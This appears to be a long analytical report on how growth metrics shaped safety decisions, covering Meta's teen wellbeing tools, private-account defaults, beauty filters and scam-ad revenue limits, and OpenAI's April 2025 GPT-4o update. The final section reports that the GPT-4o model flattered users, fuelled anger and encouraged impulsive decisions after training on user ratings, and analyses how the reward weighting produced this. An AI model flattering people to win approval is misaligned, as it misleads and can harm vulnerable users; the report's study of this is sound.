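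Volichenko's most damaging claim was that when he raised the low usage, his manager told him not to worry because the team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026) gives this quotation. Ortutay's paraphrase has "primarily" instead of "partially", which makes the claim considerably stronger. Both versions rely on Volichenko's recollection of his manager's remark, which he said fitted everything he saw at work.

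### The cross-examination

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, got Volichenko to agree that two in 1,000 was still hundreds of thousands of teenagers. That is true if Instagram had at least 100 million teenage users, since 0.2 per cent of 100 million is 200,000. That number could be worthwhile for a tool that costs little to run, but it is a poor result for one that Meta cited in earlier trials as evidence of its efforts to protect teenagers from excessive use.

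Stekloff also established that the reminder would not suit every teenager with a problem. Someone who opens Instagram 60 times a day for two minutes at a time would never reach a 10-minute limit. Turning the reminder on for everyone would not have helped some of the heaviest users, and full adoption would not have proved that it worked.

He then asked Volichenko whether a communication about the tool had been a sham. "No, it was accurate," Volichenko replied, adding that the team had reached its goal but that the goal had not been ambitious enough. The Next Web interprets this as the states' own witness declining to accuse Meta of lying about the tool, which is an important concession in a trial about deception. However, Volichenko may have been referring to a report of the team's results rather than to Mosseri's blog post, which mentioned no goal. The answer also doesn't change Volichenko's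 account of the rejected default.

Stekloff brought out that Volichenko had worked for several technology companies and had rarely stayed more than two years, so his leaving Meta after 11 months was less remarkable. But Volichenko testified under a subpoena and without pay, and he had not appeared in the earlier trials against Meta, which supports his credibility.

Mosseri offered a different explanation for the low usage. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). "We decided to push forward with it anyway." The survey figures partly support his explanation. If 33 per cent of teenagers had heard of the tool and 1.8 per cent used it, about 5.5 per cent of those who knew about it turned it on. At that rate, only about 5.5 per cent of teenagers would have used it even if all of them had known about it.

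People often leave a setting alone without having an opinion about it. More than half of the teenagers in Instagram's survey had trouble managing their time, and some would probably have accepted help if they hadn't had to find it in the settings menu. Low usage of an opt-in tool could mean that people don't want it or that they never got round to turning it on. Turning the tool on for everyone and counting how many people switch it off is a better test of whether they want it, provided they are free to do so.

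### Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically put users under 18 into a set of restrictions. Take a Break and other tools, including one aimed at late-night use, were turned on by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta reports in *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that 97 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 in the United States have stayed in the restrictions on Instagram.

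The rise from 1.8 to 97 per cent supports what Volichenko's team had said about defaults. It doesn't show that 97 per cent of these teenagers want the restrictions, because they can't leave without asking a parent. The choices of 16- and 17-year-olds, who have more freedom to change the settings, would be better evidence of what teenagers want. The figure also covers the whole set of restrictions, so it doesn't show how many teenagers pause when the reminder appears.

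Teen Accounts also protect only the people whom Meta identifies as teenagers. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by several school districts in a related case before the same judge, quotes an internal document that put the share of teenagers registered as adults at 30 to 40 per cent. If 30 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 were registered as adults and Meta found none of them, the restrictions would cover 0.97 × 0.7, or about 68 per cent, of the age group. The true figure should be higher, because Meta uses AI to look for teenagers who have given a false age.

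In court, Mosseri said that the default made the early usage figures "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Meta had made the change only after the states sued in October 2023. But Fogu said Teen Accounts grew out of a presentation his team was preparing for Mosseri in July 2023, three months before the lawsuit. By then the states' investigation was well advanced, so the dates fit either explanation, and both may be partly true.

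Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025, the first full year of Teen Accounts. Teenagers may well have spent less time on Instagram than they otherwise would have, but any loss was small enough for a company of Meta's size to absorb. The default for 13-year-olds that managers rejected in 2022 would have been a much smaller change than Teen Accounts.

### Private accounts

The school districts' brief describes a decision about default settings in more detail. Its claims are allegations by Meta's opponents, though they cite internal documents and sworn testimony. A private account lets only approved followers see what a teenager posts. The districts say that Instagram researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles in 2019, and that almost all the interviewees thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended making accounts private by default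 for all teenagers. Meta asked its growth team to study the effects, and the team predicted that the change would "likely smash engagement".

In 2020, Meta again considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. According to the brief, the growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Another internal estimate was that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Together, these estimates imply about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for every monthly user lost (5.4 million × 365 ÷ 1.5 million). In April, Meta told its wellbeing researchers that it would not create the new default.

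By August 2020, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams were all recommending that Meta launch immediately. Only the growth team objected, because it expected 2.2 per cent fewer teenagers to use the app daily after five years. Meta did not launch, and the brief quotes a document that gives the reason as "the growth impact was too high".

If the brief describes these documents fairly, they are much stronger evidence than anything about Take a Break. Staff had an estimate of the harm the feature would prevent, interviews in which users asked for it, and a written record that growth was the reason for dropping it. They had not run an experiment, so the harm prevented and the users lost were both estimates, and nobody had measured what teenagers would lose by being harder to find. In an April 2020 note, the researchers themselves argued that new users form positive connections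 with people they don't know. The districts allege that leadership had asked for a justification of a decision it had already made.

A member of Meta's growth team wrote that making teenagers' accounts private by default "was never really about increasing safety". In 2021, Instagram made private accounts the default for new users under 16, and an employee complained that this hurt engagement and retention with "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". But existing users kept their old settings, and Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing testified that new users saw a screen with "private" merely preselected. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of what a default for all teenagers would have done. According to the districts, Meta didn't introduce one until the end of 2024.

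The districts also make stronger claims about the 5.4 million figure as their brief goes on. They first describe it as "unwanted interactions". They then multiply it by 365 and describe the result as 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", and two pages later they call these interactions "inappropriate". But an unwanted message to a teenager could come from a classmate rather than an adult. Meta has objected to another figure from 2020, of 500,000 inappropriate interactions with children a day, saying that its measurements at the time counted many harmless exchanges.

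In its general answer to the lawsuits, Meta cites private accounts as proof of its good faith, listing them among the "countless decisions that could hurt engagement and growth" that it says it made because they were right. The company also argues that leaving people unprotected is bad for business, since teenagers who get unwanted advances will move to a competitor and parents won't allow an app they consider unsafe. Meta and its critics therefore agree that private accounts could reduce growth, but they disagree about why Meta took until 2024 to extend them to all teenagers, as researchers had recommended in 2019.

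### Like counts and beauty filters

The evidence on Instagram's like counts is thinner. The districts allege that Meta's researchers found users would be "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves" if Instagram hid the number of likes on posts. They say the company retreated from the plan because it was "pretty negative to FB metrics", according to a report on the brief by The Verge Today. Meta responds to such allegations by saying that its leaders weigh many considerations and that plaintiffs pick out snippets. Like counts are useful to some people, such as a young musician who wants to know which songs are popular. A company could reasonably keep them if the harm were small, but the quoted phrases don't show how large the harm or the loss in metrics was.

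The safety measure for beauty filters, which alter a person's face in photos, was to withhold the feature itself. The same report says that Meta allegedly restored the filters in 2020 despite a finding that they were "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", a disorder in which people become obsessed with supposed flaws in their appearance. The alleged reason was again that removing them could reduce growth. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that lawyers in a California state court displayed Meta documents stating that beauty filters can worsen body dissatisfaction.

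Zuckerberg defended the filters under oath in Los Angeles in February 2026, in a jury trial that Meta later lost. He said the company had found a balance "to let people express themselves the way they want" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). In the states' case, Meta argued that there was too little evidence that the filters had harmed anyone, but Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough for a trial.

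Freedom of expression is a better argument for letting adults use the filters than for offering them to 13-year-olds. The alleged internal document gives a different reason, which is growth. The company could sincerely hold both reasons, because filters that people like using are also good for growth.

### What former insiders said about pay and priorities

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, compared optional safety settings to an air bag that drivers must switch on. He also testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used those products and for how long. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he told the jury, according to Ortutay's *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026).

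Béjar's testimony fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a strong reward for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. It also supports Haugen's claim that Facebook tied staff bonuses to an engagement metric. But Béjar was an employee from 2009 to 2015 and returned only as a contractor, from 2019 to 2021, so his direct experience of employee reviews may be out of date. He also probably had no inside knowledge of why Take a Break stayed opt-in in 2022. He based his description of it as "designed to fail" on his general experience that few people turn settings on. The review forms and bonus rules would be better evidence.

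Brian Boland, a former vice president who spent 11 years at Meta, testified in the Los Angeles trial that the company's leaders, including Zuckerberg, consistently favoured growth and advertising revenue over safety. He said this contributed to his decision to leave (Daily Journal, *Former Meta vice president says growth trumped user safety*, 2026). The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) quotes him as saying earlier that "they don't meaningfully care about user safety".

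Boland was senior enough to see how Meta's leaders behaved, but his statement, which he introduced with "My feeling then and my feeling now", is an opinion about other people's feelings. He worked in partnerships and, unlike Volichenko, did not describe a particular feature that Meta turned down. His testimony makes Volichenko's story more plausible but does not confirm any part of it.

All three men had left Meta, and each said he disagreed with its priorities. People who thought the company struck a reasonable balance were more likely to stay, and the states had less reason to call them. Agreement among former employees is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Current employees, by contrast, could damage their careers by criticising Meta under oath, so Fogu's admission about defaults carries extra weight.

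### Which documents reach a courtroom

Meta objected in 2023 that the states' complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", according to JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023). The company says it has handed over millions of documents in the litigation. A lawyer could probably find some that sound callous in a collection that size from any large company, so a few cynical chat messages prove little about how a company makes decisions.

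A document that records a specific decision is harder to dismiss than a general remark. The August 2020 recommendation on private accounts lists which teams were for and against, and why. Meta could answer it by producing a later document that gives a different reason. By contrast, one document the jury saw in Oakland included the line, about demands from regulators, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The sentence doesn't identify the rule or the fine, and Fogu, listed as the document's lead author, said he couldn't remember writing it.

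The settlement also cut short Meta's chance to provide context. The trial was expected to last about six weeks but ended within about two, probably before Meta had called its own witnesses. During cross-examination, Meta's lawyers had shown the jury some documents that helped its case, including a 2023 email in which the wellbeing team told Mosseri that it wanted to lead the industry on protecting teenagers.

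The selection of evidence can also favour Meta. Volichenko testified that staff routinely marked sensitive messages as confidential legal advice, including anything they "wouldn't want the public to see". Meta's lawyers denied doing anything wrong. During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company to release the full text of an internal chat from July 2023, ruling that it had wrongly withheld parts containing business advice.

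In the chat, according to MLex, Fogu's team complained that company lawyers were cutting its presentation for Mosseri. One figure the lawyers removed showed that teenagers saw bullying, self-harm and other harmful content at 1.5 times the adult rate. A team member guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. Mosseri told the court that this was news to him and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Fogu said the team had moved the missing data to a later part of the presentation. If so, Mosseri still got the figure. If the team member's guess was right, a lack of warnings in an executive's files is weak evidence that nobody warned them.

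## Leaked documents: Meta's revenue limit on action against scam ads

The managers who kept Take a Break opt-in feared a fall in the core metrics, but nobody at the trial said how large a loss they would have accepted. Meta did set a limit for its work against scam advertisements. In the first half of 2025, it barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from actions that could cost more than 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." A revenue guardrail is an internal limit on how much revenue a team's actions may cost the company.

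The figure comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters began reporting on in November 2025. Staff in the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote them between 2021 and 2025. Reuters published quotations and short excerpts, so readers rely on its reporters for the context. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach.

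### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. The company bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95 per cent. Likely scammers below that threshold can keep advertising, but Meta charges them more.

Any such threshold balances two mistakes. Let C be the damage from banning an honest advertiser and H the damage from letting a fraudulent one continue. If the probability of fraud is p, a ban does less damage on average than doing nothing when

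pH > (1 − p)C

which means that p must be above C/(C + H). A threshold of 95 per cent is right only if C is 19 times as large as H. Some caution makes sense, because a small business that loses its ads may lose most of its customers. But it can appeal, whereas people who send their savings to a scammer often can't get them back. The threshold is easier to understand from Meta's side, since the victims bear most of H and Meta loses a customer either way.

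If the software's estimates are accurate, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90 per cent are fraudsters. Meta still sells ads to all of them, at a higher price meant to deter the fraudsters.

Big spenders also got more leeway. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Part of the gap may exist because companies that place more ads collect more strikes even if they break the rules at the same rate, but their scam ads also reach more victims.

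### Charging likely scammers more

Advertisers compete for space on Facebook and Instagram in an auction. Under "penalty bids", a policy Meta introduced in 2024, likely scammers have to pay more than other advertisers to win. This makes scams less profitable, so scammers should buy fewer ads, but Meta earns more from each ad they do buy.

Whether Meta gains overall depends on how many ads the scammers give up. If the surcharge is s and their purchases fall by a fraction d, Meta's revenue from them is multiplied by

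(1 + s)(1 − d)

With a hypothetical surcharge of 25 per cent, Meta's revenue from scam ads would rise by 12.5 per cent if those ads fell by 10 per cent, stay the same if they fell by 20 per cent, and drop by 25 per cent if they fell by 40 per cent.

Stone said that in the months after the policy began, tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, the surcharge deterred fraud and cost Meta money, which counts against the idea that the policy was a way to make money. But a ban would probably have cost more. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, calls the surcharge "a two-sided incentive" because it also gives Meta a reason to accept risky ads. He supports a proposal by Rob Leathern, a former Facebook executive, to make platforms give up whatever they earn from scam ads. Meta could then keep the surcharge as a deterrent without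 profiting from it.

A surcharge is also least likely to deter the most lucrative scams. Suppose a thousand views cost $10, or $12.50 with the surcharge. A scammer who takes $11 from victims per thousand views will stop, but one who takes $50 will carry on. The number of scam ads could therefore fall by a much larger percentage than victims' losses.

Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, was among those that paid the surcharge. Meta charged it more after finding in 2024 that over half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

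### What the figures cover

Several of the leaked figures sound alike but measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About $16 billion (10.1% of revenue) | Projected revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods | 2024 |
| $7 billion | Revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud | One year, at the rate in late 2024 |
| $3.5 billion | Revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure | Six months |
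| About $135 million (0.15% of revenue) | The revenue guardrail, which also counts honest ads blocked by mistake | First half of 2025 |
| Up to $1 billion | Fines that Meta expected over scam ads | Not stated |

The $7 billion a year and the $3.5 billion in six months probably come from roughly the same ads, since the annual rate is the same. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day. At $7 billion a year, that is about $1.28 per thousand views, a believable price for online advertising.

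Uren compares the $135 million guardrail with the $16 billion and concludes that a company willing to give up that amount "still" has a $16 billion problem. But the $135 million covers scams over half a year, while the $16 billion covers a full year and includes gambling and banned goods. A fairer comparison is with the $3.5 billion, and the guardrail is 3.9 per cent of that.

The team may have been able to do even more than that. The guardrail presumably applied to losses from new actions, on top of the scams Meta was already blocking. And when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser takes its place. If the scammer would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. If the guardrail counted only this net loss, the team could, at that ratio, remove $1.35 billion of scam ads for $135 million, or nearly 40 per cent of the six-month total. If it counted the full price of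 every blocked ad, the team could remove far less.

Meta's comparison between fines and revenue has the same weakness. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". That is true if fines total $1 billion, whether once or every year. (Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) calls the $1 billion annual, but Reuters gives no period.) However, the relevant figure is the profit Meta would lose by acting, not all its revenue from scams. If other advertisers replaced 90 per cent of the $7 billion, Meta would lose $700 million a year, so acting to avoid an annual fine of $1 billion would be worthwhile.

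According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided that the company would do more to vet advertisers only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy. In a different internal analysis, Meta estimated that it could face costs of up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' losses to scams, according to the later Reuters stories that the Pulitzer Prizes republished. By that estimate, liability could cost Meta more than it earns in a year from the higher-risk ads.

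### Whether the guardrail was a cap

Stone said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's warning to be cautious suggests that the team at least treated it as one. A forecast can work as a limit if managers have to explain why they missed it, as Volichenko said they had to with Instagram's core metrics. Meta could settle this by showing that the team had exceeded the figure without anyone stopping it.

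Meta's targets give Stone's explanation some support. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, then to 6 per cent in 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Santa Clara County objects that Meta could meet such a target by growing, without removing any scam ads. Meta's revenue rose by 22 per cent in 2025, so if revenue from banned ads had stayed the same, growth alone would have cut its share to about 8.3 per cent, achieving much of the reduction planned for that year.

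Getting from there to 7.3 per cent for a full year would have meant cutting roughly $2 billion in revenue. A guardrail of 0.15 per cent for all of 2025 would have allowed a loss of only about $300 million. The reduction and the guardrail are compatible only if other advertisers replaced most of the lost revenue, other teams made much of the cut, or the guardrail was loose.

Some limit is reasonable, because faulty software could quickly ban thousands of honest businesses, and a sudden drop in revenue would be an early sign of it. But Meta's limit made no distinction between revenue lost from scammers and revenue lost from honest advertisers. A tool that blocked $200 million of scam ads and no honest ads would fail, while one that blocked $50 million of each would pass. A limit only on wrongly blocked ads would have protected honest businesses without protecting scammers, although Meta would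 have needed to check a sample of its bans to estimate how many were mistakes.

A six-month limit also leaves out what scam ads may cost Meta later. Leathern said in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) that when people stop trusting ads, advertising becomes less effective for every advertiser. Google found a similar effect in its experiments on bad search ads.

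### Fewer reports of scams

Meta also disputes the size of the problem. Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said that Meta had made the estimate to check its plans for spending on safety, which then went ahead. He said the true share was lower but wouldn't give a figure. Meta told Platformer, for *Meta has a scam problem*, that fraud brought in less than 10 per cent of revenue, which could mean 9 per cent or 1 per cent.

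As evidence of progress, Stone said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent worldwide over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The removal figure can't fairly be compared with the 15 billion scam ads a day, because it counts ads removed, while the 15 billion counts each time a user sees one, and a single ad can reach millions of people.

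The fall in reports is better evidence, though people also report less when they think reporting is useless. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of roughly 100,000 valid reports a week, which Platformer cites as a reason for doubt. Those reports concerned messages from fraudsters rather than ads, but someone who gets no answer to one kind of report may not bother with the other. Scam ads have also become harder to recognise as AI tools have improved. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole 58 per cent fall, but Meta could test this by having staff check a random sample of ads each month.

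### The China episode

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these companies in 2024, about 11 per cent of its revenue. Its staff calculated that 19 per cent of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta set up a special anti-fraud team, and in the second half of 2024 the share of its revenue from China that came from banned ads fell to 9 per cent. The team then had to pause its work, which a document from late 2024 attributes to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies to "unlock" revenue. By mid-2025, the share was back up to about 16 per cent.

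The share fell when Meta stepped up enforcement and rose again after Meta cut it back, which is unusually good evidence that the enforcement had worked. Something else could have caused both changes, but only if it also changed both times enforcement did.

Santa Clara County alleges that the team's success eliminated more than $1 billion of revenue. This is plausible as an annual rate, since ten percentage points of $18.4 billion is $1.84 billion a year, ignoring any revenue from honest advertisers who replaced the scammers. The loss within those six months was probably smaller. The $1.84 billion is 1.1 per cent of Meta's total annual revenue, about seven times the vetting team's guardrail for the following half-year.

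Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered anyone to disband it. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said. But in February 2025, managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere, and would only "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone later described this as a decision to concentrate on the most dangerous scams worldwide. That doesn't explain why Meta readmitted the agencies, though it could be a sensible use of staff. Half of the advertising from the newly verified agencies broke Meta's safety rules, and Meta brought back the freeze in late 2024.

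In May 2025, staff again recorded revenue as a reason for limiting enforcement. They found 800 accounts that had spent $28 million in a month on Chinese ads that broke Meta's rules. More than three-quarters of the spending came through Meta's partner agencies, whose ads could keep running after software flagged them, pending review by a person. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, and first checked that colleagues working on growth wouldn't object. Meta replied that these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

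The county attributes this refusal to the revenue guardrail. The documents Reuters describes don't make that connection, although the sums are similar. Six months of such ads would be worth $168 million, more than the whole $135 million.

### Meta's part in American and British fraud

Meta's safety staff calculated in a May 2025 presentation that one in every three successful American scams involved the company's platforms. A British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54 per cent of losses from payment scams in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined.

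These figures don't show how much fraud starts with an advertisement. Uren suspects that part of the American figure is scammers using WhatsApp to talk to victims they found elsewhere, which it would be unfair to blame on Meta. Ads are also the smaller part of the problem on Meta's own platforms. Its staff estimated that, besides the 15 billion scam ads, users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid ad, such as fake dating profiles. A stricter ban threshold for advertisers would not stop the attempts made without paid ads.

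### What regulators, courts and Meta have done since

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises both Meta's assessment of the risk and its response. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press, cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can still respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is 12 times what Meta had expected to pay, although the Commission may fine it much less or not at all.

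The Commission wants Meta to know who its advertisers are, for example by verifying their identities. Meta had estimated that verifying all of them would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, 32 times the guardrail. Staff planned to announce such a policy in 2025, but the company's leaders changed their minds. Meta has since verified more advertisers. Stone said in December 2025 that verified advertisers accounted for 70 per cent of revenue, up from 55 per cent in 2024.

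In the United States, the Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, Santa Clara County in May 2026 and Rhode Island in October. Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). These lawsuits add less evidence than their number suggests. Santa Clara's lawyers relied on their own investigation and public documents, and they cite Reuters for the guardrail and the China team. They also allege that Meta can adjust the number of scam ads to hit revenue targets, but only "on information and belief", which means they believe it without direct knowledge.

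No court appears to have ruled on whether the guardrail was unlawful. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In another case, about fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces, Meta sought dismissal under Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). Santa Clara County and Rhode Island both allege that Meta helped create and target the scam ads, which could matter because Section 230 gives a company less protection for content it helped to make. If either case reaches the evidence-gathering stage, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the full February 2025 document and ask the manager who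 wrote "Let's be cautious" what would have happened if the lost revenue had exceeded the guardrail.

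## A company's post-mortem: OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Most of the evidence about Meta became public against the company's wishes, but OpenAI published its own explanation of what went wrong with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. In a post-mortem on 2 May, a week after the launch, OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had felt uneasy about the model and that it had launched the update anyway because users in an A/B test liked it.

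OpenAI's admission is strong evidence because a company has little reason to invent a mistake like this. But OpenAI also chose what to leave out. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, fills some of the gaps with interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, while others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

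### How the model learned to flatter

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, including for correctness, safety, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Those rules already prohibited sycophancy. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

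OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a plain answer higher than a flattering one by a, and user ratings score the flattering one higher by b. If user ratings get a share w of the total weight, the plain answer leads by

(1 − w)a − wb

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the lead is 0.12 when w is 0.1, but −0.04 when w is 0.3. Training switches from discouraging flattery to encouraging it as w rises past 0.25. With the same penalty as in the earlier example of training on ratings (c = 0.1), a chatbot that flattered in 20 per cent of cases before training would do so in 7 per cent afterwards if w were 0.1, and in 27 per cent if w were 0.3.

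The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have tipped the balance. This is plausible if the plain answer's lead was small. If three changes each reduce a lead of 0.12 by 0.05, engineers who test each change separately will find nothing wrong, because the plain answer falls behind only when all three are combined.

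OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences long before April 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and how the company trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. The method also greatly increased the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump".

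Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results. The thumbs ratings therefore strengthened an existing tendency, though someone who read only the post-mortem could easily conclude that the problem began with a new signal in this update.

### Why the tests missed it

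OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a rise in thumbs-up during the test mainly confirmed that the training had worked and was poor evidence that the answers had improved for users.

Some of the people who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few subjective impressions. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems, though a company that always followed its testers' impressions would probably reject some good models too.

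The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, so the task was not too difficult. OpenAI was working on its own tests and researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made this work part of its launch process. Nobody has shown that it delayed the work to protect growth. It may have prioritized risks that seemed more serious, such as help with biological weapons.

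### HH and the return rate

By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for The New York Times. The post-mortem mentions this metric only as "usage patterns". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the decision to begin tracking usage in early 2023 was controversial. Researchers who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was asked why it mattered whether people used it.

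For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. A version that staff came to call HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI had therefore favoured flattery twice, first by training on users' ratings and then by picking the version that did best with users. The second step would have favoured a sycophantic model even without the first, if one candidate was more sycophantic than the rest and users liked that about it.

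The result for HH is also some of the best available evidence on whether sycophancy is good for business. In laboratory experiments, people said they would return to a flattering chatbot, but researchers couldn't observe whether they did. Users of HH did come back more often than users of the other versions. But HH also differed from those versions in ways unrelated to flattery, so some users may have returned because it answered questions better.

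An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the metric by saying that people return when ChatGPT is useful to them. That is reasonable, and return visits are a better guide to usefulness than the length of a conversation. But in an earlier study, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, the company had reason to be careful with the metric, because a high return rate can include many people who are doing badly.

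### Whether anyone had flagged sycophancy

According to both accounts, OpenAI overrode its testers because of good results with users, gave too much weight to user feedback in training, and had no test for sycophancy. The accounts differ on several details.

| Question | The company's post-mortem | Employees' accounts in the New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| What did the A/B test show? | The users who tried the model liked it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
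| What worried the testers? | Tone and style; the model "felt" slightly off | It was too eager to keep talking and to validate people |
| Had staff raised sycophancy? | They had discussed the risk for a while, but hand testing hadn't explicitly flagged it | A team had created a Slack channel to discuss it |
| What did OpenAI go back to? | A version with more balanced answers | A March version that was also too sycophantic |

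The third row matters most because it bears on whether OpenAI overlooked the problem or knew about it and launched anyway. The staff who raised it belonged to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the New York Times that the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had created the Slack channel.

Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", but staff could still have raised it in a chat. A complaint about over-the-top praise is also a complaint about tone and style, so the two sides may be describing the same remarks. If so, the post-mortem is misleading without being false, because most readers would conclude that nobody had pointed out the flattery.

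However, the employees spoke months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong with the model, and they may remember a vague unease as a clear warning. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the Slack channel's messages from before the launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked what the company's internal messages showed about its knowledge of the risk, and who had authorised the update.

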